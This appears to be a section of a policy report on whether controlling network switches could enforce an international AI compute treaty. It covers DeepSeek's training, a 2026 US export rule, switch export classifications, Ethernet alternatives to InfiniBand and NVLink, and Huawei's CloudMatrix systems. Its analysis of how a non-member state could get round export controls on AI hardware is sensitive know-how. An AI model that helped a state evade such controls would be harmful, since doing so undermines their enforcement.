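The loss of speed seems to have been modest. DeepSeek's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations and 2.66 million GPU-hours, or about 340 trillion operations per second per GPU, compared with Meta's 400 trillion for Llama 3. DeepSeek raised its figure by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast. Its mixture-of-experts design lowered the figure, because such models are harder to run efficiently than dense ones like Llama 3.

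The link the United States had slowed, NVLink, was probably not the one that limited DeepSeek's exchanges between experts. DeepSeek put the usable speed of NVLink on an H800 at 160 GB/s, 3.2 times that of its InfiniBand connection. It calculated that, at that ratio, each token could have used 13 experts instead of eight without taking longer to send. NVLink therefore had spare capacity, and the bottleneck was InfiniBand, which the link test did not cover.

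The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has since judged that the regulators overrated the importance of interconnect speed. That looks right for a cut of this size to the scale-up network, and both the Llama 3 arithmetic and the DeepSeek run support it. A small haven may not have engineers as good as DeepSeek's, but it wouldn't have to repeat their work, because DeepSeek published its methods and released its communication software in 2025.

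This does not show that withholding switches would fail in the same way, because the H800 still had fast links and DeepSeek still had switches. If nothing had connected its servers, DeepSeek could have had at most eight GPUs working together. At the same speed per GPU, eight H800s would have taken 38 years to pretrain the model, and they don't have nearly enough memory to do it.

A haven that could get only old switches could still easily build a cluster of DeepSeek's size. By the formula for Clos networks, 96 switches with 64 ports each can connect 2,048 accelerators in two tiers. With the 12.8 Tb/s switches from the worked example, each accelerator would have 200 Gb/s, half of what DeepSeek had. InfiniBand was already the bottleneck, so halving its bandwidth would slow training much more than the cut to NVLink did. The exchanges between experts would take about twice as long as the calculations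 they had to overlap with, so training might take up to twice as long. The haven could still finish in about four months, so the old switches would slow its training but not prevent it.

The supply of accelerators limited the size of DeepSeek's cluster. In a later paper on its hardware, DeepSeek described a network of eight separate planes, each with two tiers of 64-port InfiniBand switches. The network could have connected 16,384 GPUs, about eight times as many as DeepSeek installed. DeepSeek attributed the smaller number to policy and regulatory constraints. The controls on chips had an effect in this case, though Chinese companies have since built larger clusters.

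### The rule of November 2026

The newest US controls are based on computing power and don't consider network speed. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, mainly concerns Chinese companies that rent AI chips in other countries. Until then, US export rules had mostly not covered such rentals. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

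The rule now requires a licence to export or re-export AI chips, or to transfer them within a country, if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS considers applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what online shops and social media show their users.

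"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total is about 15,800 units.

| Hardware | Approximate score | Number needed to reach 12 million |
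| --- | --- | --- |
| One H100 or H800 | 15,800 | 760 |
| One accelerator in a GB200 NVL72 rack | 40,000 | 300 |
| One GB200 NVL72 rack | 2.9 million | A little over 4 |
| DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s | 32 million | Already 2.7 times the threshold |

Under the assumptions in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 760 H100s would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about fifteen days. They would need nearly five months to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 at the speed DeepSeek achieved. The BIS threshold is therefore low enough to matter for an agreement like the draft, although BIS chose it for a different purpose.

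The cap is also so low that a single 102.4 Tb/s switch could connect the 300 newer accelerators at 200 Gb/s each. A state trying to enforce it by withholding switches would therefore have to keep almost every modern switch out of the haven.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the count covers "linked data centers", facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This summary gives no minimum speed for the links, while the draft treaty sets one of 25 gigabits per second. Leaving out a number prevents companies from designing products to fall just below it, as Nvidia did with the 600 GB/s limit, but makes it less clear which sites count together. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites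 to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

The rule also applies to chips after their sale. If a data centre starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies a year after it buys the chips, it needs a licence. A data centre that was already doing so before the rule was published has 90 days to get a licence. Members of an agreement would want a similar rule for switches, because a haven could buy them from a data centre that had bought them legally for its own use.

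A second part of the rule controls chips by destination rather than by user. It confirms that exporters need licences for three groups of countries that the United States already treats as higher risk, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass chips on. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the sales. The rule also changes what foreign foundries must presume about the chips they make, and countries that tolerate evasion may face consequences under it.

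None of this adds switches to the controls. BIS (2026) described the rule as being about "chips and servers", and the entries Morrison Foerster lists fit that description. They are 3A090, for AI chips (except its paragraph on high-bandwidth memory), and 4A090, for computers and assemblies that contain AI chips. The rule also covers related software and technology, and items that contain AI chips but fall under other entries, whose numbers include a "z". A switch could be one of those items only if it contained an AI chip.

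Nvidia's InfiniBand switches come closer to this than most, because they can add up gradients as the data passes through. Nvidia advertises 14.4 trillion operations per second for Quantum-X800. Even if all those operations were on 32-bit numbers, the score would be about 460, below the 1,600 at which 3A090 starts to apply.

### Which switches need a licence now

High-end switch chips are on the US control list, so trade publications are right in a narrow sense when they report that US rules control them. But many items on the list, including ordinary Ethernet switches, need a licence only for a few destinations.

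Ethernet switches usually come under 5A991, an entry for telecommunications equipment that includes packet switches and routers. Its speed thresholds are low, and some, such as 33 megabits per second, date from before fast office networks. BIS applies only anti-terrorism controls to this entry, the lightest kind on the list, which in practice require a licence for embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. Separate sanctions have required a licence for Russia and Belarus since 2022.

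The classifications that sellers publish fit this reading. A product list from the distributor PNY (2022) puts Nvidia's Spectrum-3 Ethernet switches, which are from the same generation as the 12.8 Tb/s switches in the worked example, under 5A991. The newer Spectrum and Tomahawk generations are much faster, but 5A991 has no upper limit on speed, so speed alone wouldn't move them to a stricter entry.

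Encryption can bring a switch under export controls, because many switches can encrypt the traffic between them and the control list has separate entries for encryption. On the support forum of the switch maker Extreme Networks, an employee told a customer that one older Ethernet switch was classified under one of these entries, 5A002, and two others under another, 5A992. 5A002 is formally stricter, but a broad exception allows most commercial sales of such equipment without an individual licence, with more restrictions on sales to foreign governments. A maker could also avoid these entries by leaving the encryption out.

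Bare switch chips have a similar status. In October 2022, BIS added a low-level entry, 3A991.p, for chips that exchange at least 150 gigabytes per second with other chips. A Tomahawk 5 exceeds that many times over. This entry may be the source of the reports of controls on switch chips, but it too has only anti-terrorism controls. The maker might instead classify the chip under 5A991, as a part for a switch, and the same controls would apply.

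It is unclear whether InfiniBand switches fall under 4A003.g or 5A991. They exist mainly to join computers into clusters and are far faster than 2.0 gigabytes per second per link, so 4A003.g fits them better than it fits Ethernet switches. But they also perform the functions of a local network, which suggests 5A991. Cisco's *Global Trade Compliance* places Cisco's products generally in Categories 4 and 5, so a networking company's products don't all have to be in the telecommunications category. The classification matters for exports to China, where 4A003.g would require a licence and 5A991 usually would not. It makes no difference for most countries that might become havens, because the GBS exception would apply.

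| Item | Most likely entry | Where a new shipment needs a licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethernet switch | 5A991 | Embargoed countries, Russia and Belarus |
| Ethernet switch with encryption | 5A992 or 5A002 | Much the same, plus some sales to governments |
| Bare switch chip | 3A991 or 5A991 | Embargoed countries, Russia and Belarus |
| InfiniBand switch | 5A991 or 4A003.g | The same, and also China and some others if 4A003.g applies |
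| NVLink switches on a board or in a rack with AI chips | 4A090, with the chips | The higher-risk groups, including China, and the five added countries |
| AI chips | 3A090 | The same as for 4A090 |

Whether a sale needs a licence can also depend on the buyer and the intended use. Selling anything in the table to a company on the US Entity List, such as Huawei, requires a licence. Marvell warns that some of its products may need one for military users in China, Russia and Venezuela. The October 2022 rule also restricted certain items meant for a supercomputer in China, so equipment that could go freely to a Chinese office might need a licence for a large cluster. This is the closest US law comes to withholding parts because of the size of the machine they will join, but it applies to China, not to havens in general.

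At the end of 2026, a state such as Malaysia needs American permission to import AI chips but not to buy the newest Ethernet switches. Broadcom can also move its switch chips through its warehouse there without permission. A haven that expected an agreement could legally stockpile switches years before it began.

To withhold switches, the United States would have to write a new export-control entry or put strict destination controls on an existing one. It would also have to decide whether the entry covered switches made abroad. The AI chip controls cover many foreign-made chips through a rule on products that depend on American technology, and the November text keeps that rule worldwide. Without a similar rule for switches, switch chips from a company such as Xsight Labs in Israel could remain outside American control even if every Tomahawk needed a licence.

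## Whether ordinary Ethernet can replace InfiniBand and NVLink

The fourth premise is that Ethernet switches cannot replace the equipment that members withhold. Exporters can ship even the newest Ethernet switches to most countries without a licence, and older ones already run in offices and data centres around the world.

"Commodity Ethernet" can mean the newest Ethernet switches or old ones. If the newest can replace InfiniBand, withholding InfiniBand alone achieves little, but members of the agreement could withhold both, because largely the same companies supply them. If old Ethernet switches can replace it too, a state outside the agreement could fall back on those, and suppliers could not prevent it.

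### What InfiniBand adds to plain Ethernet

InfiniBand doesn't drop packets for lack of buffer space. The receiving end of each link grants the sender credits for its free space, and the sender transmits only while it has credits left. A plain Ethernet switch drops packets when its buffer is full. Dropped packets hurt RDMA more than ordinary internet traffic, because engineers designed RDMA for InfiniBand's lossless links. Many network cards respond to one missing packet by resending it and everything after it.

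InfiniBand also spreads traffic better. Its switches can send each packet through whichever suitable port has the shortest queue (adaptive routing). An Ethernet switch usually picks the port by applying a fixed formula (a hash) to the packet's addresses, so every packet in a transfer takes the same path. If two transfers land on the same link, each gets half its speed, even if the links beside it are empty. Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations*, give the example of 64 machines arranged in groups and joined by eight-port switches. Machines in different groups have 16 paths between them, so two transfers assigned paths at random collide 6.25% of the time. Machines in the same group have only four paths between them, which raises the collision rate to 25%.

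Collisions do more harm in training than in other work. @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, a conference summary of a network that the Chinese company Alibaba built for training, contrasts the millions of small flows in general cloud computing with the few bursts of around 400 Gb/s that each server sends in training. With so few flows, uneven loads across the links don't average out, and the other servers have to wait for the slowest transfer.

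The ability of Nvidia's InfiniBand switches to add up gradients is easier to do without than lossless delivery or even spreading of traffic. It nearly halves the data that each accelerator has to send and receive, but in the earlier Llama 3 example this would save only about 0.13 seconds of a 6.5-second step, or 2%. The Ethernet clusters described below work without it, so a haven's clusters could too.

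### How Ethernet acquired most of these functions

RoCE, the protocol that brings RDMA to Ethernet, has two versions. According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), the first works only within a single local network, while the second wraps the messages in ordinary internet packets that routers can forward across a whole data centre. RoCE moves data in almost the same way as InfiniBand, so it also needs a network that doesn't drop packets.

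Ethernet can avoid dropping packets by using priority flow control. When a switch's buffer fills past a set level, the switch signals the neighbour sending it data to pause. Data keeps arriving until the signal takes effect, so the switch must keep some buffer in reserve. On a 100-metre cable at 400 Gb/s, about 50 kilobytes are in flight during the round trip. The larger drawback is that a paused neighbour soon fills its own buffer and pauses the switches sending to it, which also delays traffic bound for other destinations. *Congestion-Aware Path Selection for Load Balancing in AI Clusters* (2025) adds that switches can deadlock, each waiting for another.

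Operators therefore try to slow senders down before any pause is necessary. In the most common scheme, DCQCN, switches mark packets when queues grow, and the receiver reports the marks to the sender. DCQCN is hard to tune. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta started with it and then gave it up. Meta moved congestion control into the software that organises exchanges between GPUs, so that the receiver controls how much traffic senders may put on the network. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, wrote its own scheme, which also measures packets' round-trip times.

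The newest protocols use packet spraying, in which a network card sends the packets of one transfer over many paths at once and the receiving card puts each one in its right place in memory, whatever the order of arrival. Ultra Ethernet, an open standard that AMD, Broadcom, HPE, Intel and Microsoft began working on in 2022, sprays packets by changing a number in each one so that the switches' hash gives a different path. It tolerates lost packets and resends them quickly, and it has an option for InfiniBand-style credits between neighbouring switches.

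MRC, the protocol used on OpenAI's largest clusters, borrows much of this but keeps RoCE as its base. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (2026) presents it as an incremental fix for RoCE's weaknesses. Each connection rotates through 128 to 256 paths, and MRC turns off priority flow control.

Araujo and colleagues compared MRC with RoCE on 64 GPUs, using the same switches and 400 Gb/s cards. In a large all-reduce, RoCE reached only about half the possible speed when each transfer used one connection, because transfers collided. Splitting each transfer over eight connections helped, but using more added very little. One MRC connection still beat 16 RoCE connections. When the researchers dropped one packet in a thousand, large MRC exchanges hardly slowed, while RoCE performed poorly. In a separate test with 16 servers, seven senders crowding one receiver slowed an unrelated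 RoCE transfer by about 25%, even with DCQCN congestion control, but had no effect on an unrelated MRC transfer. These were small tests by the people who designed MRC, and a company that tuned RoCE as heavily as Meta did would probably see a smaller gap.

The important change for an agreement is that Ultra Ethernet and MRC manage traffic mostly in the network card, while InfiniBand does much of this in the switch. Hoefler and colleagues say that an Ultra Ethernet switch needs only ordinary hashing across equal paths and basic congestion marks. Ethernet switches have commonly offered both for a decade or so. MRC can also run over ordinary hashing, although OpenAI prefers to have the sender write the path into each packet.

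New cards could therefore make old switches considerably better. Members could withhold the cards, but cards usually come inside the servers, so a haven with recent servers may already own some that support MRC. A haven with a stockpile of H100 servers probably doesn't, since those mostly have an earlier Nvidia card, the ConnectX-7, which isn't among the cards Araujo and colleagues list. New cards also may not match old switches, because the first Ultra Ethernet products use lanes of 100 or 200 Gb/s, while 12.8 Tb/s switch chips have lanes of at most 50 Gb/s. The haven would need cards that can also run at the lower speed.

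### Large clusters on current Ethernet

Ethernet has been used to train AI models for several years. The 2023 and 2024 clusters in this table are no longer current, but they include the best-documented cases.

| Cluster | Period | Accelerators | Link per accelerator | Switch chips | Utilisation, where known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance, MegaScale | 2023 | 12,288 of Nvidia's A100 generation | 200 Gb/s | 25.6 Tb/s | 55% |
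| Meta, Llama 3 | 2024 | 16,384 H100s | 400 Gb/s | 25.6 Tb/s in the racks | 41% |
| Alibaba, HPN | 2024 | Up to about 15,000 per pod | 400 Gb/s | 51.2 Tb/s | – |
| xAI, Colossus | 2024 | 100,000 of the H100 generation | 400 Gb/s | 51.2 Tb/s | – |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 2025 | Over 100,000 | 400 Gb/s | – | – |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 2026 | 75,000 in one run | 800 Gb/s | 51.2 Tb/s | – |

Meta came closest to a direct comparison. In March 2024 it announced two clusters of 24,576 GPUs each, one using InfiniBand and the other Ethernet (Meta, 2024). According to DatacenterDynamics, the InfiniBand cluster uses Nvidia's Quantum-2 switches, and the Ethernet cluster uses a large Arista 7800 chassis along with two of Meta's own switch designs, Wedge400 and Minipack2.

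In June, Meta (2024) explained why it had built one new cluster with InfiniBand and another with RoCE, which runs over Ethernet. It had used RoCE for four years, but only in clusters of up to 4,000 GPUs, whereas it had run an InfiniBand cluster with 16,000. Meta got "equivalent performance" from the two new clusters on large language models and trained the largest Llama 3 model on the Ethernet one. It gave no figures for the comparison, and the clusters were not identical. Meta had designed the InfiniBand network for full bandwidth between any two halves of the cluster, and the Ethernet network to be built quickly. If anything, this difference makes the result stronger evidence for Ethernet.

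It took a lot of work, though. Meta's engineers mapped each kind of parallelism to a suitable layer of the network, replaced the standard communication algorithms with ones less sensitive to delay, and tried several ways of balancing the load. A haven's engineers could follow Meta's published account, but they would still need time to tune their own network.

Few of the failures during the Llama 3 training run came from the network. According to Meta's paper on the models, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Switches and cables caused 35 of them, while faulty GPUs and their memory caused far more.

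Alibaba paid more attention to failures when it designed its HPN network. Its engineers reported in 2024 that about 0.057% of the links between network cards and their first switches failed each month, enough to crash a large training job once or twice a month. Each card in HPN therefore connects to two switches. HPN also needs only two tiers of switches for 15,000 GPUs, which leaves fewer places for traffic flows to collide.

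xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, showed that Ethernet could go well beyond these sizes. Nvidia reported in October 2024 that the cluster's three-tier network, built from its Spectrum-X products, kept up 95% of its possible throughput and lost no packets to colliding flows. Standard Ethernet, Nvidia said, would have managed 60%. Nvidia was selling the equipment, but the 60% is close to what Araujo and colleagues later measured for RoCE with one connection per transfer.

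Meta then extended Ethernet across several buildings to train Llama 4. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* describes a network that directly links each building's top switches to those of the others. Messages between buildings took 30 times as long as messages within a rack. New communication software reduced the time per training step by up to 12%, and at 96,000 GPUs jobs started as much as 11 times faster with it. Llama 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, so the result also covers the kind of training that depends most on the network.

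By 2026, some leading frontier models had been trained on Ethernet clusters. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that MRC runs on all of the company's largest clusters of Nvidia GB200 accelerators, including the site in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater. Araujo and colleagues ran a test on 42,000 GPUs in which each server exchanged data with a neighbour, and the network cards reached 92% of their rated speed.

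MRC routes around most faults almost immediately, while an ordinary network could take tens of seconds, according to OpenAI. The one remaining single point of failure is the transceiver on the card itself. If it fails, all of that card's ports go down and the job stops.

One of these clusters contains both Nvidia and Broadcom switch chips. A haven could likewise mix Ethernet switches from whichever sellers it could reach.

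Ethernet on current chips can therefore replace InfiniBand. Morgan notes that many supercomputing laboratories and more than a few AI centres may still prefer InfiniBand, but they no longer need it, so refusing to sell it to a haven would barely affect a new cluster. However, every cluster since Colossus whose switch chips are known uses 51.2 Tb/s switches from Nvidia or Broadcom, so the success of these clusters doesn't show what a haven could do if both companies refused to supply it.

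### How far older Ethernet has gone

The best evidence for older switches is *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which describes ByteDance's training system. Its network used Broadcom's Tomahawk 4, a 25.6 Tb/s chip two generations behind the newest, in three tiers without oversubscription. Each GPU had a 200 Gb/s network card. On 12,288 GPUs, ByteDance trained a test model of 175 billion parameters at 55% utilisation, compared with 41% for the standard open-source software on the same cluster. Going from 3,072 GPUs to 12,288 with the same batch size lowered utilisation only from 59% to 55%.

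To reduce collisions, ByteDance connected the eight cards in each server to eight different switches and placed the servers that exchanged the most data under the same switches. It also split each switch port facing the servers in two, which made each upward link twice as fast as a link from a server. Two transfers could then share an upward link without slowing each other.

In a separate production run lasting several weeks, the system had to repair and restart training more than 100 times. About 0.5% of the machines were much slower than the rest and slowed the whole run until engineers found and removed them. A haven would need similar software to cope with these problems, though neither came mainly from the age of the switches.

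At the speed ByteDance measured, its cluster would reach 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in a little over five days. If it kept up that speed for three months, it could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, five times as many as training DeepSeek-V3 took.

Meta used switches of the same generation to train Llama 3 405B. Minipack2, the switch in its racks, also contains a 25.6 Tb/s chip. The Arista 7800 above it is a chassis with hundreds of ports that holds many smaller chips from Broadcom's Jericho line. The training run took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 38 times the draft's limit.

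The evidence that slower links can work is also fairly strong. In 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-180B, a dense model that took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train. The institute used up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon, in servers with 400 Gb/s of network bandwidth for every eight GPUs, or 50 Gb/s each. It wrote its own training software to cope with what it called "limited interconnect". Amazon's network isn't quite ordinary Ethernet, because Amazon designs the network cards and a protocol that spreads packets over many paths. Still, a small state's research institute trained a model at almost four times the draft's limit, with an eighth of the bandwidth per GPU that Meta used.

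Meta also compared InfiniBand with commodity Ethernet switches while training Llama 2 in 2023, with 200 Gb/s per GPU, and found that Ethernet scaled almost as well up to 2,000 GPUs. The SONiC Foundation's *SONiC Alibaba Data Center Network Use Case* (2024) describes an earlier Alibaba network with 100 Gb/s links to the GPUs and 200 Gb/s links above them. It gives no cluster size, so it shows only that a large company found such links worth building for AI.

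These results come mostly from A100s, and newer accelerators need more bandwidth because they calculate faster. A rough way to compare accelerators is to divide each one's peak speed by its bandwidth. A higher ratio means that more calculation depends on each unit of bandwidth.

| Set-up | Peak speed, trillion operations per second | Link per accelerator | Peak speed per Gb/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
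| ByteDance, A100 generation | 312 | 200 Gb/s | 1.6 |
| Meta, H100 | 990 | 400 Gb/s | 2.5 |
| OpenAI, GB200 | 2,500 | 800 Gb/s | 3.1 |
| Haven with H100s on one old port each | 990 | 200 Gb/s | 5.0 |
| Falcon-180B, A100 | 312 | 50 Gb/s | 6.2 |
| Haven with GB200s on one old port each | 2,500 | 200 Gb/s | 12.5 |

A haven that gave each H100 one 200 Gb/s port would have less network bandwidth relative to computing speed than ByteDance or Meta had, but more than the Abu Dhabi institute had for Falcon. With GB200s on the same ports, the ratio would be half that of Falcon's GPUs. The haven could bring the ratio back into the tested range by giving each accelerator two or four old ports, but it would then need two or four times as many switches.

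There is less evidence for switch chips below 25.6 Tb/s. Published accounts of large training runs often don't name the switch chip, so more of these runs may have used 12.8 Tb/s chips than the record shows. But replacing ByteDance's chips with 12.8 Tb/s ones looks like a small change. The old 64-port switches match the speed of ByteDance's network cards, and by the earlier formula, 960 of them would connect its 12,288 GPUs in the same number of tiers. Without faster upward links, more flows would collide, and the haven would have to compensate with several connections per transfer or newer cards.

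Old switches are less certain to work for clusters of 100,000 accelerators and for mixture-of-experts models. A cluster that large needs a fourth tier of switches, which gives flows another place to collide, and no published run on such equipment comes near that size. The evidence for mixture-of-experts models is also thin, because ByteDance's test model, Llama 3 and Falcon-180B are all dense. Mixture-of-experts models need all-to-all exchanges, which Gangidi and colleagues found took up about 66 megabytes of buffer in each first-tier switch during jobs on 128 GPUs, compared with 13 megabytes for all-reduce. A typical 12.8 Tb/s chip has about 64 megabytes of buffer in total. All-to-all traffic would probably be the first to slow down on old switches, which would make DeepSeek's methods for reducing it more important.

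The fourth premise therefore fails for an agreement with a limit near 10^24 operations, because equipment one or two generations old has already supported training well above that limit. The premise is more plausible if members only want to stop a haven from matching the largest developers. With old Ethernet, the haven would need more switches and more engineering and would lose some utilisation, and nobody has shown that old Ethernet works at that scale.

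### Training without a rack-sized NVLink network

Ethernet replaces NVLink much less easily than it replaces InfiniBand, but a haven may not have to replace all of its NVLink, because eight-GPU servers come with their own NVLink connections. Members would need to know how much the haven loses if its scale-up network connects only the GPUs within each server, instead of 72 accelerators in a rack.

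Limiting the scale-up network to eight GPUs hinders the training of dense models only slightly. ByteDance, Meta and the Abu Dhabi institute all trained on eight-GPU servers. ByteDance split each layer across the eight GPUs in a server and divided the layers among eight groups of GPUs for its 175-billion-parameter model, or 35 groups for one with 530 billion. Dividing the layers this way, called pipeline parallelism, made up for the small scale-up network but left GPUs idle some of the time.

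Mixture-of-experts models lose more performance because their data exchanges take several times as long between servers as within a rack. DeepSeek's software hid most of that delay at 400 Gb/s, but the delay would be much greater in a haven with both small servers and slow Ethernet.

Inference slows down when a model doesn't fit in one server, because every new token has to wait for exchanges over the slower network. Better software can shorten that wait. Meta's communication library cut the time to generate text with Llama 4 Maverick across several servers by 15% to 80%, depending on the set-up. Each generation of server also has more memory, so larger models fit in one server. DeepSeek-V3 needs two H100 servers, but a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s has about 1.4 terabytes of memory, enough for two copies of the model at one byte per parameter. A haven with B200 servers could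 run a model of that size within each server, though fewer users could share each copy than in a 72-GPU rack.

### Substitutes for NVLink

Some accelerators need no switches inside the server. AMD's MI300X connects directly to the seven others in its server. Intel's Gaudi 3 has 24 built-in Ethernet ports of 200 Gb/s, of which 21 connect directly to the seven other accelerators in its server and three connect to the outside network. Members can't limit these direct connections by withholding switches, so they would have to withhold the accelerators.

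Joining more than about eight accelerators at full speed usually requires switches, and Nvidia is no longer their only supplier. Cooney lists Arm and Qualcomm among Arista's partners for its Ethernet scale-up designs, so the designs may eventually connect accelerators from several companies.

Broadcom announced Tomahawk Ultra, an Ethernet chip for scale-up networks, in July 2025. It forwards 51.2 Tb/s, passes a packet on in about 250 nanoseconds, and has three functions that plain Ethernet lacks: credits that let a device send data only when its neighbour has room for it, automatic resending on each link, and adding up data inside the switch. In effect, Broadcom has put most of InfiniBand's special features into an Ethernet chip. To withhold it, members would need the cooperation of Broadcom, TSMC and their governments, which they would also need to withhold ordinary Ethernet switches.

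UALink changes the list slightly more. It is an open standard for scale-up networks from a group that includes AMD, Google, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. Its first full version, released in April 2025, allows up to 1,024 accelerators in one network. Marvell and Astera Labs, a smaller Californian company, have been developing switch chips for it. Members would also have to ask Astera Labs, but the US government already has authority over that company. Because the standard is open, a company in another country could also design a UALink switch. That company would still need a factory able to make a very fast chip, and its customers would need accelerators with UALink connections.

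None of this helps a haven whose stockpile consists of Nvidia accelerators, which work only with NVLink. A haven that had bought AMD's newest rack, Helios, wouldn't need NVLink. AMD designed the 72-accelerator rack to carry UALink's protocol over Ethernet switches with Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, which companies also use to join racks into a cluster. A ban on NVLink switches therefore wouldn't affect Helios, but a rule on high-capacity Ethernet chips would cover both its scale-up and scale-out networks.

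## Whether Huawei and other Chinese firms could supply a haven instead

The main switch suppliers outside China are under the jurisdiction of the United States or of governments that often work with it. Chinese suppliers are not, and the fifth premise is that they cannot or will not sell a haven the switches that other suppliers withhold. It is doubtful that Huawei cannot, because it puts its own switch chips in AI systems that Chinese companies use every day. It is less certain how many switches Huawei could spare and whether the Chinese government would let it sell them.

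### How CloudMatrix 384 connects its accelerators

In March 2025 Huawei began delivering the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which joins up to 384 of the company's Ascend 910C accelerators on one scale-up network. Huawei's cloud business rents out the same machine as CloudMatrix 384. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the network, which uses Unified Bus (UB), Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's NVLink.

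The network has two layers of switch chips. Each of the system's 48 servers contains eight accelerators, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips, so the lower layer has 336 switch chips. The upper layer has another 112, in seven groups of 16. Each of a server's seven switch chips connects to a different group, with one link to every chip in that group. Data passes through one switch chip to reach another accelerator in the same server and three to reach another server.

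Each upper chip has 48 ports, one for each server, which limits the system to 48 servers. With eight accelerators per server, that makes 384 accelerators. To add a 49th server, Huawei would need either a third layer or chips with more ports.

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025) that the company's next accelerator would have 2 terabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth, 2.5 times the 910C's. The 910C therefore has about 0.8 terabytes per second, counting both directions. An H100 has slightly more over NVLink (0.9), and an accelerator in Nvidia's NVL72 rack has more than twice as much (1.8), but those networks join eight and 72 accelerators, while the 910C's joins 384.

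The same figure shows roughly how fast the switch chips are. A 910C has two dies, or pieces of silicon, with seven UB links each, so each link carries about 230 Gb/s in each direction. An upper chip with 48 such ports forwards about 11 Tb/s, which is close to the speed of the old 12.8 Tb/s switches in the earlier examples and about a ninth of that of Broadcom's Tomahawk 6. Huawei made up for the chips' modest speed by using 448 of them for 384 accelerators.

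Zuo and colleagues, from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, report that bandwidth between accelerators in different servers is less than 3% lower than between accelerators in the same server, and that the delay is less than a microsecond longer. They also ran DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Each accelerator processed 6,688 tokens per second when reading prompts of about 4,000 tokens. When writing answers, it produced 1,943 tokens per second if each user waited up to 50 milliseconds per token, and 538 if the limit was 15 milliseconds.

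Relative to the accelerators' peak speed, the reading result and the faster of the two writing results beat published figures for Nvidia's H100 and H800. The narrow lead is weak evidence, because Huawei ran the test itself and the Nvidia figures come from other software. The system's support for one expert per die across 320 dies is stronger evidence. This setup spreads a model over 160 accelerators in 20 servers, which puts a heavy load on the network, yet the accelerators still worked efficiently.

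Those results are for inference. For training, Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend accelerators at 30% utilisation. China Telecom also trained its TeleChat3-MoE models on Ascends, so at least one company besides Huawei can train models on them.

A haven with one CloudMatrix system could break the limit of 10^24 operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues without any scale-out switches. Xu gives the system's speed as up to 300 × 10^15 operations per second. At half that speed, it would reach the limit in about eleven weeks.

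The design's drawbacks are its size, cabling and power use. The system fills 16 racks, four of which hold only upper-layer switches, and it has 5,376 links between the two layers. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it draws about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as an NVL72. The power use might not matter much to a haven with cheap electricity.

### What Huawei has announced and what it has delivered

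In September 2025 Xu described a series of much larger systems. Only the system in the first row of this table was in use at the time.

| System | Accelerators | Status or planned date, as of September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD | Up to 384 | Over 300 deployed since March 2025 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Up to 8,192 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | Over 520,000 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
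| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | Up to 15,488 | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Atlas 960 SuperCluster | Over 1 million | Fourth quarter of 2027 |

If Huawei kept to this schedule, the first Atlas 950 systems began reaching customers only at the end of 2026. The Atlas 950's specifications are therefore what Huawei has promised, whereas the Atlas 900 has been in use for more than a year.

Huawei promises that optical links in its Atlas 950 SuperPoD will join 160 cabinets spread over 1,000 square metres, giving each accelerator 2 terabytes per second of bandwidth with a delay of 2.1 microseconds. Accelerators would occupy 128 of the cabinets, which works out at 64 each, the same number as in a rack of Huawei's UB-Mesh design. Xu said that existing technology provided only about a fifth of the bandwidth such a system needs between cabinets, and that optical links were not reliable enough over these distances.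 Huawei redesigned the optical modules and the chips that drive them, which Xu credits with making the links 100 times more reliable. These claims lack the kind of outside evidence that exists for Ethernet clusters in the United States.

If the Atlas 950 performs as Huawei promised, one SuperPoD could reach 10^24 operations in under six days, assuming it runs at half its peak speed and does 16-bit arithmetic at half the 8-bit rate.

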